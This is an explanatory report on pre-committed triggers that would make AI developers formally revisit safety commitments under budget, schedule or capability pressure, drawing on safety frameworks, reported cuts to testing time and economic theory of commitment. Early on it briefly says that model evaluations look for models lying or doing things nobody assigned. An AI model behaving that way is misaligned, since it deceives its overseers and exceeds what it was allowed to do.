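# Pre-committed triggers for revisiting AI safety commitments under schedule or budget pressure

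## Safety commitments and the pressures on them

A pre-committed trigger is a rule that an AI developer adopts in advance, requiring it to formally reconsider its safety commitments once spending, time or a model's capability passes a stated level. Developers commit to testing their models, protecting them from theft and sometimes holding back their release. Keeping these commitments takes money and time, usually long after the developer made them and often in the weeks before a launch.

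### Developers, models and safety frameworks

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their main products are large language models, programs that take in text and produce text, computer code or actions on a computer. A model consists mostly of a huge set of numbers called weights. Developers train it by adjusting the weights over weeks or months until it performs well on a vast body of data and practice tasks. This calculation runs on many thousands of specialised chips, and "compute" can refer to either the calculation or the chips. During training, developers save intermediate versions of the model, called checkpoints.

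To evaluate a model, researchers give it questions or staged scenarios and study its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, in hacking or biology for instance. Others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned. The results guide repeated rounds of fixing and testing, after which the company decides whether to release the model to people outside the company. The science is weak, and Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to learn much from a test beyond its specific setting.

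Most large developers have written down what they will do with the results. A safety framework is the published document in which a developer sets out its safety commitments on severe risks and how it decides whether it has met them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025, identified nine elements, and counted the companies that include each.

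| Element of the framework | Companies, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds (levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards) | 9 |
| Security for the model's weights | 11 |
| Safeguards on a deployed model | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full ability | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
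| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the framework | 12 |

All twelve companies say how they will change their framework, but only eight say when they would stop developing a model. The frameworks were voluntary at first. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but much else still depends on promises. In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document pledging to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

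### If-then commitments

Most frameworks contain if-then commitments, which state that if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place, and that the developer will delay the model if necessary. Holden Karnofsky gave an early general statement of the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He had helped develop the approach with METR in 2023, and he credits the term to an earlier paper. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

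His worked example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The "if" is that a model can advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing such a weapon, which he calls a tripwire capability. In his notes he roughly describes the person as having a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months, and says a "substantial" chance might be anything above 10 percent. The "then" is that the developer may deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and may store the weights only where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. The weights need protection because whoever holds them can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither deploy nor keep the model, which in practice means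 pausing development at the first warning signs.

Nobody can test directly whether a model has crossed the tripwire, because that would involve making the weapon. Developers therefore use easier tests that a model would have to pass long before it reached the tripwire. Karnofsky suggests a buffer, meaning that developers would act when those tests show the tripwire is near, without waiting for proof that the model has crossed it.

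Conditional commitments have political appeal because someone who expects dangerous models next year and someone who never expects them can agree to the same one. The sceptic expects to pay for little more than the testing. These commitments also help with planning, since a company that forecasts a dangerous capability in two years knows how much security it must have built by then. In a review of its Responsible Scaling Policy after two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) called this effect an "internal forcing function" and credited it with better filters against weapons-related requests. Anthropic also reported that the policy's thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial did not settle the matter,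 partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. He proposed that early commitments include an escape clause, allowing a developer to stop adhering if a rival that ignores such rules comes close to building more capable models. The clause is a reasonable response to an unfair race, but it means that competition, which makes the commitments hard to keep, can also be a legitimate reason to abandon them.

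### Where the pressure falls

Shortage of money or time bears hardest on a few commitments:

- the time allowed for testing
- the staff and compute given to safety work
- the security work that has to come before a release
- the willingness to hold a finished model back

Holding a model back costs a developer revenue from the first day, and it can shorten a test or underfund a safety team without anyone outside noticing. Security takes a long time to build, so a company that starts late cannot catch up in the final week. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as saying that its security and safety teams had to increase hiring sharply to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its next class of models.

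In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests from months to days, according to the summary in Chivers (2025), *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*. The report compared o3, then new, with GPT-4, which had six months of testing, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved said the work was less thorough and had too few resources. OpenAI had promised special tests in which it trains a model further to bring out its most dangerous abilities, but it had run these only on older, weaker models. It had also tested checkpoints instead of the finished product. One tester called the new pace "reckless", as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

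OpenAI responded that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing faster. Both claims may be true, and all these accounts rely on a single newspaper report with unnamed sources. However, Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* relays that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Faster testing resolves this concern only if the automated tests can find the kinds of capabilities that took people two months to find.

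The evidence for 2026 is less direct, and much of it concerns the time between releases. Anthropic publishes a long safety report, called a system card, with each major model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is dated September 1, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 followed on September 22. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon was the fourth Gemini 4 model in roughly seven weeks that autumn, and it replaced a model introduced only on October 1, as Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* reports.

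A short gap between releases does not prove that testing was rushed, because companies can test several models side by side, and a model that closely resembles its predecessor may need less fresh evidence. Google says that Neon keeps the same protections against severe misuse as the larger version. But companies also use similarity between models to justify inadequate testing. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, six weeks after the previous version, and skipped some of the manual testing, reasoning that its Mythos model was already more capable. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the commentator thezvi (Zvi Mowshowitz) accepted that reasoning in this case but disliked the habit. He warned that a developer could withhold one model as too dangerous, then cite that model's existence as a reason to take less care with the next. Three months earlier, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, he had argued that capabilities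 were advancing much faster than Anthropic could maintain its formal tests. On AI research tasks, the tests could no longer rule out that the model had reached the next threshold, and the company went ahead based on a survey of its own employees.

Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. In November 2026 the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, one of which, the safety lab Apollo Research, is to keep a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. That is much longer than a few days, but thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. None of these accounts gives a number of testing days to compare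 with the 2025 figures. They do support the claim that developers now have to decide whether to release a model, and are tempted to hurry, far more often than they used to.

A company that misses a release date can also face public ridicule. Google had said its flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive in June 2026. According to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026), it still hadn't arrived by early September, though Google had shipped four of its smaller Flash models in 106 days, and Meta's chief AI officer was taunting Google online with the words "gemini who?"

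The financial pressure is easiest to see at Anthropic, because the company has had to disclose its finances to investors. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that the company's amended prospectus of November 2, 2026 listed about $895.4 billion in spending commitments, "substantially all" of them for compute and infrastructure. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, so the commitments equal about thirteen years of sales at that rate, though the comparison is too harsh because revenue is rising fast. The near-term position is comfortable. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* reports that about $70 billion falls due within twelve months, against $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. But the company usually books its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, well before anyone can test the models that will run on it.

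Revenue from new models pays for the chips. Anthropic told investors that new models drive customer usage, and therefore revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*). The company called safety work "resource-intensive" and said that it must divide limited funds between compute, expensive staff and safety. In one sample week in July, about 6 percent of its AI research compute went to safety. A single week doesn't show the trend, but a share that small would be easy to cut when customers are waiting for capacity.

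### What a trigger is

A trigger is a measurable condition, fixed in advance, that obliges a named party to carry out a stated response when the condition holds. Suppose a developer commits to eight weeks of outside testing for every major model. A trigger attached to that commitment might require the head of safety to open a review within five days and publish the outcome if the launch plan leaves fewer than six weeks for testing. The trigger doesn't itself add testing, but it ensures that a specific person has to respond when testing is cut short.

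Unlike a trigger, a scheduled review starts on a set date regardless of events. One example is Anthropic's Risk Reports, which the company committed in February 2026 to publish every three to six months. An approval gate blocks every release until someone approves it or a set period ends. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a time-limited gate. A developer would file a fingerprint of a new checkpoint with an auditor and could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. Real rules mix these types. For example, annawang's scheme also includes a trigger, because the wait applies only once a model is substantially more capable than the last one to complete it.

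Every if-then commitment contains a trigger, with the capability threshold as the condition and the safeguards as the response. The triggers in this report instead require a reassessment, a formal review in which reviewers may keep, strengthen or relax a commitment and must record why. They are meant to replace ad hoc relaxation, in which people under pressure weaken a commitment without following a procedure agreed beforehand.

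Three kinds of condition can set off such a review. The first is compute or spending above plan. Anthropic had such an overrun in the third quarter of 2026, when demand exceeded the capacity it had booked and it bought $5 billion of short-term computing at well above its usual price. The second is a deadline, either a release date that slips, as Gemini 3.5 Pro's did, or one that stays fixed while the work required before it grows. The third is a capability overrun, in which a model turns out more capable than its developer forecast when planning the safeguards. Anthropic has also warned investors that, with its models now contributing to its own research, progress could move "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to the filing quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

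A forced reassessment can protect a commitment, because a named person has to give a written reason for a decision that might otherwise be made by default. It can also lead to the commitment being relaxed. After a long and candid review, Anthropic adopted a framework that dropped its earlier promise to pause. Version 3.3 of that framework, which accompanied Claude Opus 4.8, narrowed the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons from models that could significantly help people develop them to models that could stand in for scarce, world-leading experts. Anthropic called the change a clarification in its system card, while thezvi called it a weakening, since the new test is strictly harder for a model to meet. Anthropic disclosed the changes in its *Risk Report* (2026) for August, which has an entry for an updated threshold on these weapons and another on the automation of AI research.

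Some loosening of this sort will be justified. People wrote the early thresholds for models that nobody had yet seen, and if a review could only tighten a rule, staff would have good reason never to start one. But the reviewers are usually also responsible for the launch date and compute costs, and a formal procedure can make their decision look legitimate in a way that a quiet shortcut would not.

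## Deciding whether to bind a developer in advance

Managers can reconsider a safety commitment at any time, with or without a trigger. In the week before a launch, they know more than anyone did when the company wrote its safety framework. Anyone who argues for binding them in advance therefore has to explain why the later, better-informed decision would often be worse. Economists and psychologists have offered several explanations, some much better supported than others.

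### Costs that are close

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, argued that a person who is free to reconsider a plan will generally not follow it later, even if nothing unexpected happens. In his model, people give each future date a weight that depends on its distance. As time passes, every date gets closer and the weights shift, so the plan that was best in January may not be best in June. Economists call this time inconsistency. It disappears only if the weight falls by the same proportion for each unit of delay (the weight at distance *t* is *k* to the power *t*), because then the relative weight of two dates never changes.

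Suppose a week of testing before a release causes a developer a loss of 50 from delay but avoids 80 in later harm, and the manager in charge halves everything that isn't immediate. Months ahead, both amounts are in the future, so the manager compares 25 with 40 and plans to test. At the deadline, the loss from delay is immediate but the harm is still distant, so the manager compares 50 with 40 and skips the test, although nothing about the model or the market has changed.

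Binding the manager makes sense only if the plan was better than the later choice. Strotz was reluctant to say that plans are better in general. He thought of a person at different times as different people and saw no neutral way to rank their wishes, though he did suggest trusting people's decisions about dates that are not close. Safety commitments are an easier case because much of the harm would fall on outsiders, who have no reason to accept the halving. Testing comes out ahead, 80 to 50, when the figures are not halved.

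A developer that is steadily impatient has no reason to bind itself. If it compares 50 with 40 both when planning and at the deadline, it never intends to test, so somebody else would have to impose the rule.

Strotz argued that people who foresee their own inconsistency can precommit, either by removing the later option or by "contriving a penalty" for their future selves. Or they can choose the best plan they will actually follow. In the example, suppose a half-week test costs 25 and avoids 52. Its net gain is 27, slightly less than the full test's 30, but the manager will run it, because at the deadline 25 is less than 26. A developer that can't bind itself credibly may do better to promise less.

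### What other people expect

Managers might not be short-sighted. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that a policymaker who gives the future its full weight can still get a bad result by choosing what is best at each moment. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, but once the houses are there, protecting them is worth the cost of dams and levees. People know this, so they build, and the government pays to protect them. Each decision is sensible when the government makes it, but a law against building would have left everyone better off.

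What people do in the first period depends on what they expect the government to do in the second. A government that decides afresh in the second period ignores this effect, because the first period is already over. Its choice matches the best overall plan only if the effect is zero or makes no difference to the outcome. Kydland and Prescott therefore preferred rules, and they added that this was not because policymakers are "stupid or evil".

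AI developers can face the same problem as in the flood plain example. If product and sales teams expect managers to drop any testing that doesn't fit the schedule, they will leave no time for it and promise customers an early date. By the deadline, running the test would mean missing that date, and even an unbiased manager might be right to skip it. This explanation is in some ways stronger than Strotz's, since it doesn't require anyone to be irrational. It also implies that a trigger could be useful without ever firing, if people plan differently because it exists.

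Kydland and Prescott wanted rules to be simple, so that departures would be obvious, and slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested a two-year delay before new monetary and fiscal rules took effect. That is far too long for AI developers, which release several models a year, but a delay of a few months would still stop a company from amending a rule in the week it wants to break it.

### Escalation of commitment

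The people who decide on a launch have usually invested a lot in the project already. *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) describes a role-playing exercise in which 240 business students made investment decisions. Staw varied whether the student was personally responsible for the first decision and whether it turned out well. *Escalation of Commitment in Individual and Group Decision Making* (Bazerman, Giuliano and Appelman, 1984) reports that earlier research of this kind found that, after bad news about an investment, managers put more additional money into it if they had chosen it themselves than if a colleague had. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, and many attribute it to a wish to justify the first decision.

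If Staw's effect is real, bad evaluation results could make an executive who approved a training run push harder for release, which time inconsistency alone wouldn't predict. But the evidence is mixed. Singer and Singer (1986) recreated the condition in which the effect should be strongest and saw no escalation. Their participants either cut the funding of the division they had chosen or gave similar amounts to both divisions. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists two later attempts, a failure in 2021 and a mixed result in 2022.

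Experiments with senior executives come closer to a product launch. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) found that executives were strongly biased toward continuing with new products that were failing, and tested five remedies. Giving the executives better information did little, partly because they distorted it to make the launch look more successful than it was. Letting them set their own stopping rule at launch also did little. The two most effective remedies were a stopping rule that someone else had set in advance and a new decision-maker to choose whether to continue. Using a new decision-maker worked slightly better, but no remedy removed the bias completely.

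This result is awkward for AI developers because most of them write their own thresholds. It comes from a single set of experiments on ordinary products, so it doesn't prove that self-written triggers are useless, but it suggests that a developer should get an outsider to help set the level, or hand the decision to someone who didn't plan the launch. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested the second idea in a working organisation and found conditional support for making different people responsible for the first decision and later ones.

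### An exit with a price

A developer that forbids every departure from the commitment will also rule out some that are right. Suppose the loss from a delay would be 200 instead of 50, perhaps because the new model fixes a security flaw that attackers are already exploiting in the old one. Skipping the week of testing is then the better choice even on the full figures, which put the loss from skipping at 80.

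A penalty for abandoning the commitment addresses both cases. Suppose a manager who skips the test immediately incurs a penalty of 20, in money, reputation or trouble. Testing avoids that penalty, so the manager subtracts 20 from the loss caused by delay.

| Situation | Cost of delay, less any penalty avoided | Later harm, as the manager weighs it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning months ahead | 25 | 40 | Test |
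| Deadline, no penalty | 50 | 40 | Skip |
| Deadline, penalty of 20 | 30 | 40 | Test |
| Emergency, penalty of 20 | 180 | 40 | Skip |

Any penalty between 10 and 160 leads the manager to the right decision in both the ordinary case and the emergency. This wide range is encouraging because nobody could set the penalty precisely. The exact amount matters for cases in between. With a penalty of 20, the manager tests only when delay costs less than 60, and wrongly skips the test when delay costs between 60 and 80. A penalty of 40 would prevent this mistake.

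In 1992 Susanne Lohmann worked out an escape clause for central banks. A government that wants low inflation can appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, but such a banker will respond too weakly to a severe shock. In her solution, the government keeps the power to override or dismiss the banker but incurs a loss if it does so. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter*, describes the result. In normal times the government would lose more than it gained from an override, so the banker's policy stands. In an extreme shock it would gain more than it lost, and the banker, knowing this, changes policy just enough to prevent an override, so the government never incurs the loss.

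A head of safety whom the chief executive can overrule only in public would be in a similar position. The head of safety could insist on the test when delay costs 50 but would have to concede when it costs 200. A record with no overrides is therefore hard to interpret, because either the commitment is holding or the head of safety may be conceding early.

A company that wrote its own framework can rewrite it, so someone also has to enforce the penalty for departing from it. Lohmann assigns this role to an audience that notices departures and can punish them. Voters can punish a government severely, but they rarely follow a complicated excuse. Specialists can follow one, but they have less power. Germany's central bank announced a monetary target every year from 1973 and regularly missed it. It explained each miss to a small expert audience, and its reputation survived. The gold standard was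 much simpler to monitor, but countries that left it faced heavy penalties. Outside evaluators could probably tell an AI developer's true emergency from a pretext, but they can't impose much of a penalty unless customers, regulators or the developer's own staff act on what they report.

An exit can also weaken the commitment it belongs to. Obstfeld argued, in work on exchange rates, that escape clauses can help in principle, but that a government with limited credibility may end up much worse off with one than under an irrevocable rule. The same could happen in the testing example. If product teams expect the test to go ahead, they plan around it, and the delay costs 50. With the penalty of 20, the manager tests. If they expect an exit, they promise customers an early date, which raises the cost of delay to 70. The manager now compares 50 (70 minus the penalty) with 40 and skips the test.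 A penalty of 20 can therefore lead to either outcome, and in this example only a penalty above 30 rules out skipping the test.

### How much freedom to leave

The penalty treats every departure alike. A developer could instead limit its managers' choices and leave them free within those limits. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) studied this trade-off for a person who saves for the future. The person doesn't yet know how badly they will need money, which makes freedom valuable, but they will also be tempted to overspend, which makes restrictions valuable. No one else can observe the need. Amador and colleagues found that the best set of options always includes a minimum level of savings. Even the greatest foreseeable need would not justify spending above some level, so the person can rule out that spending in advance without preventing any that would be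 justified.

The best rule always includes a minimum, but a minimum alone is enough only under certain conditions, which Amador and colleagues set out in a 2003 version of their paper. Roughly, the likelihood of a need must not fall too sharply as the need gets larger. If it does, the person may do better to rule out some intermediate options as well, so that a slight need can't be an excuse for moderate overspending. The 2003 version also covers cases where one person's choice harms others, which makes it more relevant to safety testing than a model of household savings might seem.

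An AI developer can commit to a minimum, such as six weeks of outside testing, and leave managers free to choose anything longer. This works well if the developer can foresee how great the need for a shorter period might become. Often it can't, so the commitment needs some way to go below the minimum.

*Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2020) finds that if someone can check a claimed need at a low enough cost, the best arrangement is a threshold with an escape clause. It allows free choice up to the threshold and requires proof of need beyond it. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes a similar arrangement in world trade rules, where governments may set any tariff below a negotiated cap but must show that circumstances justify going above it. A developer could likewise require anyone who wants less than six weeks of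 testing to prove the emergency to a person outside the launch team.

### Reviews, stops and the objections to them

A trigger can force a review, in which case work continues unless the reviewers decide otherwise. It can also force a stop, which halts the launch or training run until someone meets a stated condition. In the testing example, a review is a small exit penalty of time, paperwork and some embarrassment. If the penalty to the manager is less than 10, it won't change the decision. A stop with no exit is an unlimited penalty, so it would block the release even when the loss from delay is 200.

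Critics of triggers can fairly object that nobody knows enough to set numbers years ahead. Strotz thought uncertainty was the reason people bind themselves so rarely. Lohmann argues that people often don't know which variables will matter, let alone their values. Anthropic found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected, which suggests that AI has this problem too. A badly chosen number does less damage if it triggers a review, which wastes a few days, than if it triggers a stop, which can do serious harm. However, a review trigger tied to the wrong quantity may never fire, so a developer would still want some reviews on fixed dates. Uncertainty can also favor rules over discretion. Kydland and Prescott thought steady rules were safer than active management as long as economists didn't understand the business cycle.

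False alarms are a more practical worry, and they matter much more when a trigger requires a stop than when it requires a review. Suppose one launch in twenty has a serious problem, and a trigger fires on 90 percent of those launches and 20 percent of the sound ones. In 1,000 launches, it will fire on 45 that have a serious problem and 190 that don't, so about 19 percent of the alarms are real. If acting on a real alarm avoids 80 units of harm, acting on the average alarm avoids about 15. A review that causes 5 units of harm is therefore worthwhile, but a week's stop that causes 50 is not. The stop would be worthwhile only if at least 62.5 percent of alarms were real, while the review needs just over 6 percent.

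That calculation assumes that reviewers examine every alarm properly. They may stop doing so if four out of five alarms are false, and a review is easier to treat as a formality than a stop is. The remedy is to begin each review with a short check, record how many alarms led to a change, and adjust the trigger level if almost none did. Changing the level should take time, for the reason Kydland and Prescott gave.

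A trigger that carries a penalty also gives people a reason to hide that they have met its condition. A launch team that can hide this avoids the penalty of 20 and is back to comparing 50 with 40. If outsiders discover one concealment in four, the punishment for it must exceed 40 to keep the ordinary test in place, and 80 before a team in a real emergency would rather leave openly. Raising the penalty for leaving openly without improving detection therefore makes concealment more attractive. A stop with no exit gives an even stronger reason to conceal, because the team that would lose 200 from a delay would hide the problem unless the punishment exceeded 640.

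The best reply to this objection is to choose a condition that is hard to hide. Lohmann gives the example of ridges on the edges of coins, which let any shopkeeper see whether someone had shaved off some of the silver. Outsiders can similarly see a release date, but not a team's private estimate of how dangerous its model might become.

The broadest objection is that good judgement beats a rule, but judgement under pressure did poorly in at least one well-known exercise. In *Social Irresponsibility in Management*, Armstrong had groups play managers of a company that sold a dangerous drug. None of the 57 control groups would withdraw it, and 79 percent actively tried to keep it on the market, a decision that 97 percent of questionnaire respondents called irresponsible. Armstrong attributes the difference between the groups' choices and the respondents' judgement to the role of manager. The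 exercise had no real victims, which may have made the players more callous than real managers would be, but real managers also have salaries and careers at stake.

However, a rule is not always better than discretion. Orphanides (1999), then at the Federal Reserve, found that when discretion brings useful flexibility, a rule is best only in certain circumstances. The executives in the experiments by Boulding and colleagues also did slightly better with a fresh decision-maker than with a fixed rule. These findings are a good argument against most stops but a much weaker one against reviews, because somebody has to bring in the fresh decision-maker at the right moment, and a trigger can do that. The objection applies in full, though, if the managers who set the launch date conduct the review themselves.

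### When to bind

A fixed trigger is likely to do better than judgement at the time if most of the following hold:

- Managers predictably choose differently under pressure than they planned to, and the people who would bear the harm would prefer the plan.
- Other teams set schedules and make promises according to what they expect the managers to do.
- Whoever would decide at the deadline also chose the project or its launch date.
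- Someone outside the launch team can see whether the condition holds.
- Leaving costs enough to discourage ordinary excuses, but less than a true emergency would.

Binding a developer in advance is likely to do worse than leaving it free to decide later if the important information has yet to arrive and nobody can say what to measure. It is also likely to do worse if the people who wrote the rule were under as much pressure as those they hope to bind, if only people who would be worse off after an alarm can see whether the condition has been met, or if rivals remain free and delay does more harm than it prevents. A developer whose managers already test when they should would gain nothing and would still have to deal with false alarms. Waiting also has some value while the right measure is unclear, because a company can add a trigger later more easily than it can drop one without losing trust.

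Most of these conditions count more heavily against stops than against reviews, but stops become worthwhile as the possible harm grows. If the harm in the false-alarm example were 800 instead of 80, a week's stop would break even if only 6.25 percent of alarms were real. Since 19 percent of that trigger's alarms are real, it would easily justify a stop.

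## Choosing the measure: compute, money, time or capability

A developer preparing a new model usually commits the money first, often a year or more ahead. It then uses the compute, finds out what the model can do, and settles on a release date. A trigger can use any of these four measures. The measures that change earliest leave the most time to respond but are the poorest guide to how dangerous the model will be.

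### Compute and effective compute

A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will need before the run starts, and can count the operations as they happen. The developer can therefore set a compute trigger for an evaluation halfway through training, when changing course is still fairly easy. An auditor could also check the count against chip purchases and electricity bills.

Raw compute doesn't account for better algorithms. If researchers find a way to get the same performance from a third of the operations, the count falls but the model is just as capable. Developers correct for this with effective compute, which the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined as roughly the compute that training a model would have taken without improvements in technique. Anthropic proposed to track it through measures such as loss, a score for how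 badly a model predicts text it has not seen.

To calculate it, researchers fix a reference recipe, meaning the training methods of some past date. They train models of several sizes with that recipe and plot loss against compute. They then measure the new model's loss and read off how much compute the old recipe would have needed to match it. Suppose the old recipe reaches a loss of 2.0 with 10²⁵ operations and 1.9 with 4 × 10²⁵, while the new methods reach 1.9 with only 2 × 10²⁵. The new model's effective compute is 4 × 10²⁵, and its algorithmic gain is 2. In general:

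effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic gain

Yearly growth rates multiply in the same way. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, gives an example in which hardware triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 9x. If progress were twice as fast, two years' growth would happen in one year, or 9 × 9 = 81x. The policy uses these round numbers to explain a definition, and they are not measurements of Anthropic's growth.

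Three developers once tied their evaluations to growth in effective compute. Anthropic's 2023 policy required a new evaluation after every 4x increase, even in the middle of a training run. The December 2023 beta of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for one after any increase of more than 2x or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every 6x increase. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, an *m*-fold increase takes 12 × ln *m* / ln *g* months.

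| Interval | Months at 3x a year (hardware alone) | Months at 9x a year | Months at 81x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x (OpenAI, 2023) | 7.6 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 4x (Anthropic, 2023) | 15.1 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| 6x (Google DeepMind, 2024) | 19.6 | 9.8 | 4.9 |

A company that counted only its chips would wait 15 months for a 4x increase. By then its algorithms would also have improved fourfold, so its effective compute would have grown 16x. The main advantage of effective compute, also shown in the table, is that the interval between evaluations shortens when progress speeds up, without any change to the policy. At 81x growth a year, Anthropic's 4x rule would require an evaluation every 3.8 months, as often as OpenAI's 2x rule does at 9x. But a thorough evaluation can take weeks. OpenAI's rule would require one every 1.9 months at 81x, and each round would barely finish before the next was due.

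A rule of this kind can still miss large gains in capability. Loss on ordinary text is a poor measure of gains from fine-tuning (further training on narrower tasks) or better tools. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both added a three-month interval to catch those gains, and with growth of 9x a year, the three months would nearly always pass before the compute threshold was reached. A small model trained on a larger model's answers can also be much more capable than expected from its own training compute.

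The rule is also easier to game than a count of chips, because the company owns the reference recipe. If a team reports an algorithmic gain of 2x a year when the true figure is 3x, apparent growth drops from 9x to 6x a year and the 4x interval lengthens from 7.6 to 9.3 months. An outsider who had not seen the reference curve would struggle to challenge the reported figure.

OpenAI has since proposed that the industry use a simpler pacing measure, the perplexity of a model after pretraining, which is the first and largest stage of training. It published this figure for its own models in November 2026, as thezvi notes in *AI #196*. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. The figure is available early and needs no reference recipe. However, comparing companies would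 still require a common test text that none of them had trained on, and perplexity also doesn't reflect the effects of fine-tuning and tools.

Anthropic's record in 2026 is a strong reason not to rely on raw compute. METR spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal research and found that its models' benchmark scores had been rising at about 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. A trigger that counted only computing operations would not have detected the acceleration.

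### Time

A calendar interval needs no measurement, and anyone can see whether a report is late. Regular reviews also catch the gradual gains that a compute count misses. But a fixed number of months covers more change as progress speeds up.

METR's time horizon gives a rough measure of how much more capability now changes in a fixed interval. It is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, according to *METR Time Horizons*. In November 2026, it put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Over any interval, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2 raised to the power of the interval divided by the doubling time, so six months used to bring a 1.8-fold change and now brings about a 3.2-fold change. To cover the same change as before, a six-month interval would have to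 shrink to about three months. In 2024, Anthropic instead lengthened its interval from three months to six because teams were rushing their tests.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks exaggerate how fast useful ability is growing because their tasks are tidier than real work. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real tasks that its models complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. If he is right, calendar intervals become outdated more slowly than the 3.2-fold figure suggests. They would still become outdated, so a developer could write the interval as "six months or one doubling, whichever comes first".

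A time trigger can also be tied to the schedule, for instance to a launch plan that leaves less than six weeks for outside testing. It can fire as soon as somebody writes the plan, often months before the launch. But a test can meet the six-week minimum and still be useless, for example if two people spend eight weeks on work that needed twenty people. A team can also reach the minimum by counting days spent testing a checkpoint that differs from the finished model.

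A schedule is hard to audit if nobody outside the developer has seen it. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of six weeks or more. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that only Anthropic knew the original date and only Anthropic will know when training begins. It accepts that something probably moved, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. A developer could answer the objection with little effort by giving an outside evaluator a dated copy of each plan.

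### The rules in force at Google and Anthropic

Neither company's current framework has a fixed compute multiple. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, relies mainly on capability. Google calls its capability thresholds for severe risks critical capability levels, and it sets an alert threshold slightly before each one. The alert is meant to trigger if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Google has also introduced tracked capability levels for less severe risks. These are separate thresholds with their own safeguards, not alerts.

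Google carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model to outsiders. Later versions get a smaller check, the material capability change assessment, usually after a round of further training. Staff look at the version's origin, size and general benchmark scores, and may run light versions of the dangerous-capability tests. Google repeats the full assessment before releasing the version if it has meaningful new abilities or materially better performance, and if Google believes the change could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Staff can come close to measuring the first condition, but the second depends largely on the judgement of people who may want to release the model.

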